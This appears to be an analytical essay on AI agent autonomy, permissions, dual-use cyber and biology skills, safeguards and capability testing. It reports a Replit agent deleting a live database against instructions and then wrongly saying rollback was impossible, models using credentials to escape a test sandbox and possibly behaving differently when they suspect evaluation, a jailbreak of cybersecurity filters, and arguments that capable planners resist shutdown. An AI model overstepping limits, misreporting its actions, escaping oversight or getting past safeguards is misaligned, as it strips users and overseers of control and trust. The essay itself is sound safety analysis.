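Companies can also reduce risk by limiting how much an agent does before it involves a person. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can browse the web, run code and write documents. Its user asks for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The model, tools and request stay the same across five levels of autonomy, and only the user's role changes.

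| Level | User's role | How the work proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs the research, and the agent helps with searches, summaries and code. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over any part of it. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks the user for advice and preferences. |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants to take a consequential step. |
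| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only watch or switch it off. |

If the agent picks an unreliable dataset at Level 1, the user can ignore the suggestion. At Level 5, the dataset goes into the final report unless the agent notices the problem itself. The same mistake by an equally capable agent can therefore have different consequences depending on its level. Like the SAE levels, this scale describes who does what, but a developer can change an agent's level in its settings.

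A lower level does not always mean less risk. Feng and colleagues worry that users at Level 4 will approve actions without thinking. They also point out that if an agent needs only one easy approval to earn money on its own, it is about as risky as an agent that needs none. The level shows when a person could intervene, and the experiment with Anthropic's testers shows how seldom that person may do so. (Feng and colleagues also propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may run.)

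### How ExxonMobil sets the limit

The ExxonMobil framework turns this design choice into a procedure. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, from C1 (tools such as image classifiers) to C5 (systems able to run an entire operation). They then judge whether the risk is acceptable at the highest autonomy that rating allows. If it is not, they lower the permitted autonomy on a scale that runs from A5 down to A1, where a person starts and controls every task. If even A1 is too risky, the company must redesign the system.

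This decision depends largely on whether the agent's actions can be undone. At A3, the agent works under supervision, and its actions must have a person's approval, be reversible or have some other protection. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that saves its changes in a version-control system, so engineers can restore an earlier version. Commands that an agent sends to a chemical plant do not qualify as reversible.

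The company lets its drilling-data agent, rated C4, act at A3 because people can check its results against reliable data, most of its repairs can be undone, and each of its component agents reasons through only three or four steps at a time. The oil-well adviser, rated C3, runs at A2 and can only make recommendations. People can't check its conclusions as directly, and engineers often need experience to interpret them.

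The drilling system also shows why a company should rate a whole system and not only its parts. Each component agent has a C3 rating, but together they find a gap in the data, diagnose its cause and start a repair, which is a C4 task. A company that approved each agent separately could underestimate what the agents can do together.

### Risk and autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls, or individual uses of a tool, by agents running on the company's models. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible.

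The model Claude made all these judgements from the context around each call. Anthropic's checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share is probably lower than 73%. The study also counts calls rather than deployments, which gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits.

The 0.8% figure is compatible with Waghmare and Sufi's 21.5%, because a company may give an agent many tools whose effects are hard to reverse, but the agent may rarely use them. Even at 0.8%, an agent taking 1,000 actions a day would take eight irreversible ones.

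Claude also scored risk and autonomy from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores for groups of similar actions.

| Type of action | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden backdoors to steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Putting bug fixes into live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
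| Checking that computer systems are running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The backdoor and system-checking groups have the same autonomy score but very different risk scores, so risk depends at least as much on what an agent does as on how independently it does it. Few groups scored high on both autonomy and risk. People may be supervising risky work more closely, or they may not yet have found many uses for unsupervised agents in it. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations. Some of the actions may have been simulated, and Anthropic suspects that many of the apparent data thefts were security tests.

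Judging by other figures in the study, autonomy does not seem to depend on capability alone. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew steadily from under 25 minutes to over 45, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users were learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, although improvements to the product probably also contributed.

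### Defects by capability and context

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) tried to measure the effects of capability and surroundings separately. It tested three models of increasing capability on healthcare and finance tasks, each in a poor and a good "context". The good context had clearer instructions, better reference material, more tightly specified tools and stronger guardrails. The table shows the share of 10,000 conversational turns that contained a defect, such as an unsafe action, a misused tool or an invented fact.

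| Model | Poor context | Good context |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 98.4% | 52.1% |
| Medium | 49.8% | 0.5% |
| Strong | 49.0% | 0.8% |

A medium model in a good context did far better than a strong model in a poor one, and switching from the medium to the strong model made almost no difference in either context. But the weak model still failed in half of its turns after every improvement to its context, so good controls could not make up for a lack of skill.

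The design limits what these results show. The tests consisted of traps meant to provoke failures, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary use. All three models belong to the Llama family, and AI models scored the results using software from Bousetouane's own company. The most important limit for the question of separation is that the good context combined many changes. Some, such as clearer instructions and better reference material, help an agent do its job, while guardrails restrict it. The study therefore shows that the same model can be much more reliable in one setting than in another, but not how much of the difference comes from permissions.

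### Does risk rise with autonomy?

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more control people hand over to an agent, the more ways it has to harm them. Errors can accumulate over many steps, and actions that are safe separately may be harmful in combination. The paper defines a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code beyond limits set in advance. Developers of less autonomous agents decide which functions exist and can block the dangerous ones. An agent that can write new functions can cause security failures its developers never considered.

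Mitchell and colleagues reviewed how products and research papers describe agents rather than counting incidents, so their review is better evidence that risk rises as people give up control than of how much it rises. It is also compatible with separating capability from risk, because they object to giving up control and prefer semi-autonomous systems in which people keep some of it. A developer could follow their advice with a very capable model.

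Coding agents are useful because they can write and run code, so the risk of letting them run it is hard to remove. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a script called setup.py. The request looks routine, but whoever approves it allows everything in the script. Similarly, blocking the delete command does not prevent deletion if the agent can still run any program. Isolation can still limit the damage, because it restricts what a program can reach no matter what the program contains.

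Mitchell and colleagues also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People discovered the mistake by comparing separate warning systems. The example supports human control, but it also shows that a reviewer needs time and an independent source of information. A user who has only a few seconds to review an agent's command, and only the agent's own description of it, may have neither.

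### Pressure for wider access

Limits reduce risk only while people leave them in place, and users have good reasons to remove them. A sandbox needs new settings for each new ability, and a task that needs the internet may not work inside it at all. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's command-line users have at some point bypassed its permission requests or told it to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off.

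*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 cases the user had let the agent approve its own actions. These cases show that a permission system can fail to protect the person using it. The reports cannot be used to estimate how often automatic approval leads to trouble, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong.

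As an agent becomes more capable, people have more reason to give it access to live systems, because a reliable agent saves more time with each added permission. Anthropic's usage study found that new users had all of Claude Code's actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with long experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they had not stopped supervising it. But an interruption comes after the agent has started to act, which makes it more important that its actions can be undone.

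Even limits that people keep can fail. In 2026, agents that their developers believed were isolated for testing reached real outside systems.

### Actions that nobody can reverse

The most serious objection to relying on undo is that some digital actions are permanent. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, in what first appeared to be a permanent loss. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) reports that SaaStr's founder, Jason Lemkin, had told the agent not to change any code without permission. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible, but according to Fortune (2025) he recovered the data, and in a post quoted by LatestLY he wrote that "the rollback did work".

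The deletion was therefore reversible, but Lemkin could easily have lost the data by believing the agent. An agent's statement about whether its action can be undone is poor evidence, and a practice recovery before anything goes wrong is much better. The case also shows how an instruction differs from a permission. Lemkin had told the agent to leave the code alone, but it still had the access to delete the database.

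Replit responded mostly by changing what the agent could reach. Without needing a less capable model, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and developed a mode in which the agent can plan but not touch live code.

Other actions are permanent in a stricter sense. Restoring a backup can't undo the leak of a customer list, and someone who receives a payment by mistake may refuse to return it. For these actions u is close to zero, so the protection has to come before the action, as it does for a car.

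Software still has an advantage here, because an agent can usually wait for approval. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that applies once an agent has read data. From then on, any action that could send information out needs approval, unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied the rule to recordings of earlier tests in which attackers had planted instructions for an agent. They could identify the action that carried out the attack in 29 of the successful attacks. The rule would have held that action for approval in all 29, compared with 18 under a simpler rule that allowed reading and required approval for changes. Across 1,209 ordinary runs, the first rule would have led to 1,904 approval requests, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule.

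Catching each of the 11 additional attacks depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible way to send data out, since the request itself can contain information. An administrator who classed web browsing as harmless reading would have missed them. The rule only pauses the action, so a person must still notice what is wrong with it.

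## Whether some digital skills are dangerous whatever the permissions

Approval gates, sandboxes and backups protect people from an agent's mistakes, but much less from a person who wants the agent to do damage. A thief who runs a coding agent on a rented server chooses its permissions, approves its commands and doesn't want to undo the results. The companies under attack can still secure their own systems, but they can't control the agent.

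Harm on the road mostly comes from too little skill, so a more capable self-driving taxi hurts fewer people. Someone could use a car as a weapon, but that takes little driving skill, so better software would add little to the danger. By contrast, an agent that breaks into computers does more harm as it becomes more skilled. If the same skill is also useful, making the agent more capable increases both the benefit and the danger, and permissions help only if the person who sets them means well.

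### Finding flaws in software

A dual-use skill has both useful and harmful purposes. The clearest digital example is finding vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let someone make a program do things its owner never intended. Suppose a car rental company's booking site has a flaw that exposes one customer's records to another. A security engineer and a thief would both read the code, look for places where it uses information without the necessary checks, and write a short program, called an exploit, to confirm that the flaw is real. The engineer would run the exploit only on a copy of the site and then repair the code, while the thief would run it on the live site and take the records.

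Defensive and malicious uses of the same skill differ in who is acting and on which system, and an AI model often has no reliable way to learn either. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) treats a request to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous, because defenders routinely need to do this, but treats a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. Even this distinction is not always clear, since a security team may want such a chain to learn whether several small flaws add up to a serious one.

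This ambiguity was central to a dispute in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model with filters meant to block risky cybersecurity work. Researchers at Amazon found a way to word requests that got past the filters. The model identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls on June 12. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until July 1.

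Anthropic concluded that the researchers had obtained only routine defensive work. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it was right to make the comparison with other models, because a leak matters to the extent that it gives an attacker something new.

Defenders can also use bug-finding skill first. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), a Mozilla engineer said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in the Firefox browser. A better bug-finder can therefore lower the risk for software whose makers fix flaws quickly. But in Mozilla's scans, the newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, found bugs at roughly twice its predecessor's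 rate. An attacker with such a model would presumably find new flaws too, including in old devices that nobody updates.

### Harmful knowledge in biology

Biology has the same ambiguity. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom. A hostile government could describe a weapons project in much the same terms.

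Some harmful knowledge in biology has fewer ordinary uses than knowledge of software flaws, though. A programmer has to understand how code fails to write good code, so it is hard to see how a coding model could lose the ability to find flaws and remain good at its job. Few people who use a general-purpose model need to know how to make a virus spread more easily. Without that knowledge, the model could still write software, explain a blood test or teach school biology. The loss would mainly affect virologists, toxicologists and drug developers.

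Biology also involves physical work. A coding agent can find a flaw, write the exploit and run it without anyone's help, but a person who wants to grow a virus needs equipment, materials and laboratory skill. A model's knowledge is dangerous only to the extent that it helps with these.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of how much LLMs help novices with laboratory work. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks, they worked alone in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on five tasks that together resemble reverse genetics, which means making a virus from its genetic sequence. They produced a harmless virus that carries a fluorescent protein. Each participant had a list of goals and a well-stocked laboratory but no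 instructions, so they had to work out which materials to use.

Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. The 76 in one group could use the internet but no AI models, and the 77 in the other could use both. The models came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 series, Google's Gemini 2.5 series and several OpenAI series, including o3 and GPT-4.5. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the study ended, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. The filters that normally block dangerous biology questions were off, so the results reflect the models' knowledge without that restriction.

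Four people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with them and 55.3% without, not quite a statistically significant difference. They helped less with assembling DNA, partly because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to handle cells more clearly than text does.

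The trial was too small to rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps measured. The models probably helped a little, but they did not give novices the skills of a virologist.

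Models have improved a great deal since then. Anthropic wrote in August 2026 that Fable 5 could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes results from an exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 to plan difficult biology projects. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The equivalent estimate for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. In a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without Mythos 5.2.

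This exercise measured written reports, though, and no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants' impressions are also weak evidence of how much a model helps. During the 2025 trial, people without AI became more confident that it would have helped them, while people with it became less confident. Neither study shows what a novice could do at a laboratory bench with a model from late 2026.

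### Leaving the knowledge out

A developer who wants to keep a model's useful abilities and lose the harmful ones can intervene at several points.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | What the model learns | The ability to use harmful information that someone supplies |
| Removal after training | How the model processes a topic | Much of the underlying knowledge, which more training can revive |
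| Training the model to refuse | How the model responds to a request | The knowledge and the skill |
| Filters on requests and answers | What passes between the user and the model | The whole model |
| Restricted access | Who can use the model | The whole model |

Filtering is the only method here that tries to prevent the harmful capability from forming. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested it in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. They used an AI model to extract suspicious terms, such as "pathogen", from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology. A simple search then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier decided which flagged documents to remove. More than 90% of documents passed the search and skipped the classifier, so filtering added less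 than 1% to the computation needed for training.

The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which came to 8.4% of the documents in the main training stage and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. Many of those documents must have been harmless, but the models' scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not fall noticeably.

O'Brien and colleagues tested what knowledge the filtered models had lost, using a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology relevant to weapons. Always picking the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer without reading them. They also ran a version in which the model assessed each answer separately, and on this the filtered models did no better than chance.

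The filtered models also resisted retraining. O'Brien and colleagues trained them for 10,000 more steps on about 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of the kind of text the filter had removed, and the models still resisted learning it. Several hundred steps or fewer are usually enough to undo earlier safeguards. But this retraining took only about 17 hours on two processors, and a government or a well-funded group could use much more computing power.

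Filtering does not stop a model from using information it is given later. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a scientific abstract containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could therefore recover some of the missing knowledge, although its user could run the same search. The models were also small by current standards, and a much larger one might work out some of the missing facts from the biology it did learn.

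This weakness can be useful in a model that stays on its developer's computers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could train a model without dual-use knowledge, then connect it to a database of that knowledge for trusted users only. Access to the knowledge would then be a permission that an administrator could grant or withdraw. This would not work for finding software flaws, which depends more on reasoning about code than on knowing facts.

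A more recent example involves a skill rather than a body of facts. While training Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in 2026, Anthropic limited their gains in some kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models, because those gains could speed up AI development. According to Help Net Security, the company says the models perform about as well as Opus 5.5 in those areas and that related abilities, such as agentic coding, did not suffer. If so, a developer can hold back a narrow skill in a leading model without weakening related ones. However, holding a skill at the previous model's level is easier than eliminating it.

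### Removal, refusals and filters

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a finished model. One technique, circuit breaking, trains the model so that forbidden topics scramble its internal processing. O'Brien and colleagues found that this suppressed the biology about as well as filtering did, but further training on ordinary encyclopedia text, with no particular connection to biology, quickly undid the suppression. This suggests that the technique had mostly blocked access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

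Circuit breaking's one advantage over filtering was that it impaired the model's ability to answer from a harmful passage it was given. Combining the two methods protected the model better than either did alone, but no combination withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the relevant text.

Adding false information worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on biology papers rewritten to be full of errors, hoping that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. The models often scored higher on the dangerous questions, possibly because they still learned from the fake papers which answers sounded like biology.

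Refusals and filters don't remove a model's knowledge or skill. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a pathogen still has the information, and a user may find a wording that gets it out, known as a jailbreak. Filters use separate AI systems to check the user's requests and the model's output, so an attacker has to get past them too. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model completely jailbreak-proof, so it blocks many requests that are almost certainly harmless to ensure that a jailbreak that shifts the boundary slightly still doesn't reach anything dangerous.

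The rarer harmful requests are, the more harmless ones this margin blocks for each harmful one it stops. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten requests in a million are harmful and that a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the rest. It would block about 10,000 harmless requests to stop about ten harmful ones. Blocks like these can make the model useless to a biologist or security engineer. After the Amazon finding, Anthropic trained a filter that stopped the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but the filter also blocked ordinary coding and debugging more often.

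### One model under two sets of safeguards

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two products built on the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but its filters block high-risk cybersecurity tasks, such as writing exploits, and most biology research. Organisations that want fewer restrictions can apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. In effect, the company grants permission to use a skill, much as an administrator grants permission to use a database.

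When Fable 5.2 blocks a request, an older, weaker model answers instead, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Users and attackers alike then get at most what that model can provide. Anthropic found that, because of this fallback, the original Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher on skills such as exploit development. The fallback therefore removes the risk added by the new model but not the risk the old one already carried.

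Fable's safeguards seem to make it only slightly less useful outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3% on a test of scientific research by agents, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The safeguards greatly reduce its usefulness within the restricted fields. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including many about symptoms and laboratory results.

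Better filters have since reduced the number of harmless requests blocked. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* put the share of sessions affected at launch below 5%. An update in August cut the number of biology requests passed to an older model by about 85%, and Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests overall than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's, but this is harder to check, because harmful requests that get through are harder to count than harmless ones that are blocked.

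Verifying users shows who is asking, which a filter cannot do. It is less useful for establishing which system they mean to attack, because a vetted company may employ a thief or leak its password. A partial solution is to offer the skill inside a product built for defence. For example, corporate customers outside the cybersecurity programme can use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a service that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether anyone has fixed them.

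### When the weights are public

All of this depends on the developer keeping control of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Some companies publish their weights, so researchers can study the model and anyone can run or adapt it. An attacker can then run a copy without filters or identity checks, and a little more training can undo the model's refusals or restore skills the developer tried to remove. The developer cannot recall the copies. Of the methods in the table, only filtering the training data keeps much of its effect, and an attacker with the resources for enough retraining can overcome that too.

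Secrecy does not protect a capability forever either. O'Brien and colleagues cite estimates that public models trail the best private ones by six to twelve months. Competitors can also copy a private model's abilities without its safeguards by training their own model on its answers, which is called distillation. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sends a weaker model some of the requests that look like distillation. Anthropic says the techniques in Fable 5.2 reduce the data distillers can collect by 90% to 99%.

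Restricting access to a dangerous skill therefore mostly delays misuse. In cybersecurity the delay helps because defenders can repair software before attackers have an equally good model. In biology it helps less because defenders can't patch the human body as they can software, and vaccines and better detection take longer to prepare.

### Why skilled planning might be dangerous for any goal

The skills discussed so far do harm when a person misuses them. A more ambitious argument is that planning itself becomes dangerous once an agent is good enough at it, even if nobody has bad intentions. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a robot built to play chess would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off, and would try to acquire more resources. Bostrom (2012) generalized the point in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing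 that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. He called this "instrumental convergence".

The argument needs four premises:

1. The agent chooses its actions by how well their expected results serve a goal.
2. Resources, continued operation and freedom from interference help with most goals.
3. The agent is capable enough to recognise this and to obtain them.
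4. Nothing in its goal or its surroundings makes obtaining them too costly.

An agent that keeps a company's database running cannot do its job if an administrator switches it off, and it could repair more faults if it had more login keys. An agent that cared only about the database would therefore have a reason to collect keys and avoid being switched off, even if it were not hostile to anyone.

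Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) proved a version of the claim that these means help with most goals, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. They modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. They defined the power of a state s as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(s) − R(s)]

- V(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, with later rewards counting for less.
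- R(s) is the reward for s itself.
- γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight later rewards get.
- E is the average over a range of possible reward functions, which stand for goals.

The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. A state has high power if an agent starting there could do well at many different goals.

The theorem applies when the futures one choice keeps open include a copy of every future another choice offers, plus others. Whatever rewards are assigned to the states, consider every way of shuffling those rewards among them. At least half of the shuffles that favour one choice over the other favour the choice with more options. For example, suppose an agent cares only about its final state, and that switching it off leads to one such state while staying on lets it reach any of nine others. If each of the ten is equally likely to have the highest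 reward, staying on is best in 90% of cases.

The proof is sound, but it counts possible goals and does not show which goals real systems have. Developers train agents on particular tasks rather than picking goals at random, and they can reward agents for stopping when told, which would put those agents in the remaining 10%. Defenders reply that training is imprecise, so a system may end up with a goal that nobody chose. This is possible, but a goal produced by imperfect training would probably still resemble the intended one more than a random goal would.

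Another objection is that the theorem describes agents that choose perfectly, whereas trained models follow habits that training has reinforced. Turner later argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a system trained with rewards does not necessarily adopt reward as its goal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends the theorem to many imperfect ways of making decisions. The extended theorem no longer assumes perfect choice, but it still counts a decision-maker's possible settings without showing which of them training produces.

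Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to study agents with random goals. He found a bias towards keeping their present desires, leaving less to chance and having more choices later, but not towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. He concluded that even if goals are random, these biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

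The argument that capable planners will seek power assumes that extra resources are worth pursuing, and permissions affect whether they are. An agent with ten minutes to repair one fault gains little by seizing more servers, and a well-isolated agent may be unable to seize them. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) accept the argument only on the condition that the system and its constraints make extra resources worth pursuing, and they hold that not every capable AI must seek power. But people want agents for longer and more open-ended tasks, which weaken those constraints. The argument is therefore a good reason to watch skilled planners closely, but it does not show that planning skill alone makes an agent dangerous.

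Recent tests support this more modest reading. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, even as the models became more capable. But Mythos 5.2 also expressed suspicion more often than earlier Claude models that it was being evaluated, and a model that behaved well only when it suspected a test could produce the same low figure.

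## Testing what an agent can do and what it tends to do

Anthropic's sandbox scenarios measured a tendency, because they tested whether the models would escape a sandbox weak enough to allow it. Tests of hacking skill measure a capability. One can rise while the other falls, so an evaluator has to decide which one matters. The choice depends on how capability and risk are related.

A high score on a test of a skill is a warning if harm grows with that skill, but reassuring if harm comes from having too little of it. For example, a database agent that repairs 95% of the faults in a test looks safer to the company that uses it, but more dangerous to everyone else if the skill also helps intruders. If the danger lies in how a system chooses among the things it can do, the test has to give it a choice. If the danger lies in what the system can access, an evaluator can learn a lot by reading the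 code and settings around the model, without running it.

### Building a capability test

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks a capability test into parts, including a task, the system being tested, its inputs, the criteria for a good answer, a metric and a baseline. To test a database agent, an evaluator might plant 50 faults in a copy of a database and ask the agent to repair them. A program would compare the repaired tables with the correct ones, and the metric would be the share of faults repaired. The baseline might be the share that a human engineer repairs in the same time.

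Carro and colleagues count a model's settings, its tools and the amount of computing it may use as part of the system under test. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that some of the software around a model, such as memory and planning modules, is meant to improve its performance. A model that fails a test with basic software can therefore pass it with better software.

Evaluators who want to rule out a dangerous skill have to get the best performance they can from the model, because a user may later get better results by giving it better tools, clearer instructions or more time. They also have to consider whether the model is deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR, a research group that tests AI models, checked for this before OpenAI released GPT-5. An AI system reviewed the model's reasoning, which helped METR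 conclude that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable than it is. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions to give METR more confidence that the results were not misleading.

### What success and failure show

A model's failure on a well-run test of a dangerous skill is good evidence of low risk from that skill, since a system can't do deliberate harm that is beyond its ability. But by the rule of three, a model that fails 60 independent attempts to break into a test network could still have a success rate of 5%. At that rate, an attacker with 100 attempts would have a 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

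Passing a capability test shows only that an agent could cause harm. Any competent coding agent can write a command that deletes a database, so testing that skill would not distinguish a careful agent from a reckless one.

An evaluator who fears misuse should worry about a model that succeeds once in 20 attempts, but a company relying on an agent needs it to succeed almost every time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* defines reliability as consistent success over repeated trials and notes that in many settings it matters more than capability.

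### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks and has models attempt the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

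An agent with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure does not show that it can safely be left alone for 27 hours. The horizon for more reliable work can be far shorter. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%. If the same ratio applied to a 27-hour horizon, the horizon at 80% success would be about two and a half hours.

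The human task times used to calculate the horizons are also uncertain, which leaves the length of the horizons less certain than their growth trend. When ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if the people METR timed were systematically faster or slower than typical experts, by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

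Real work is often harder to check than test tasks. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models did worse on the tasks in METR's update that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures imply a 50% horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of the longest horizon METR has reported, though the models and the ways of judging success differed.

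Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents can do in practice, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. The criticism is fair if someone uses the horizon to predict how much work an agent will take over. It matters less for ruling out dangerous skills. A test that is easier than real life is cautious for that purpose, because a model that fails the tidy version of a task will probably fail the messy one too.

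### From scores to safeguards

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a developer commits to stronger safeguards. Below the threshold, the developer relies on the model being unable to do serious harm. Above it, the model could do such harm, so the developer has to prevent it in other ways.

Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point when the company's models help it make two years of progress in one. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal. In August 2026 it said it did not believe its models had reached this point, and it gave METR 11 weeks inside the company to examine the claim.

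METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed by October, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the increase to AI, which implies that AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times, just under the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already. The estimate is too imprecise to establish whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold, so a cautious developer would add the safeguards when the top of the range first reaches it.

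Outsiders also have limited ways to check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

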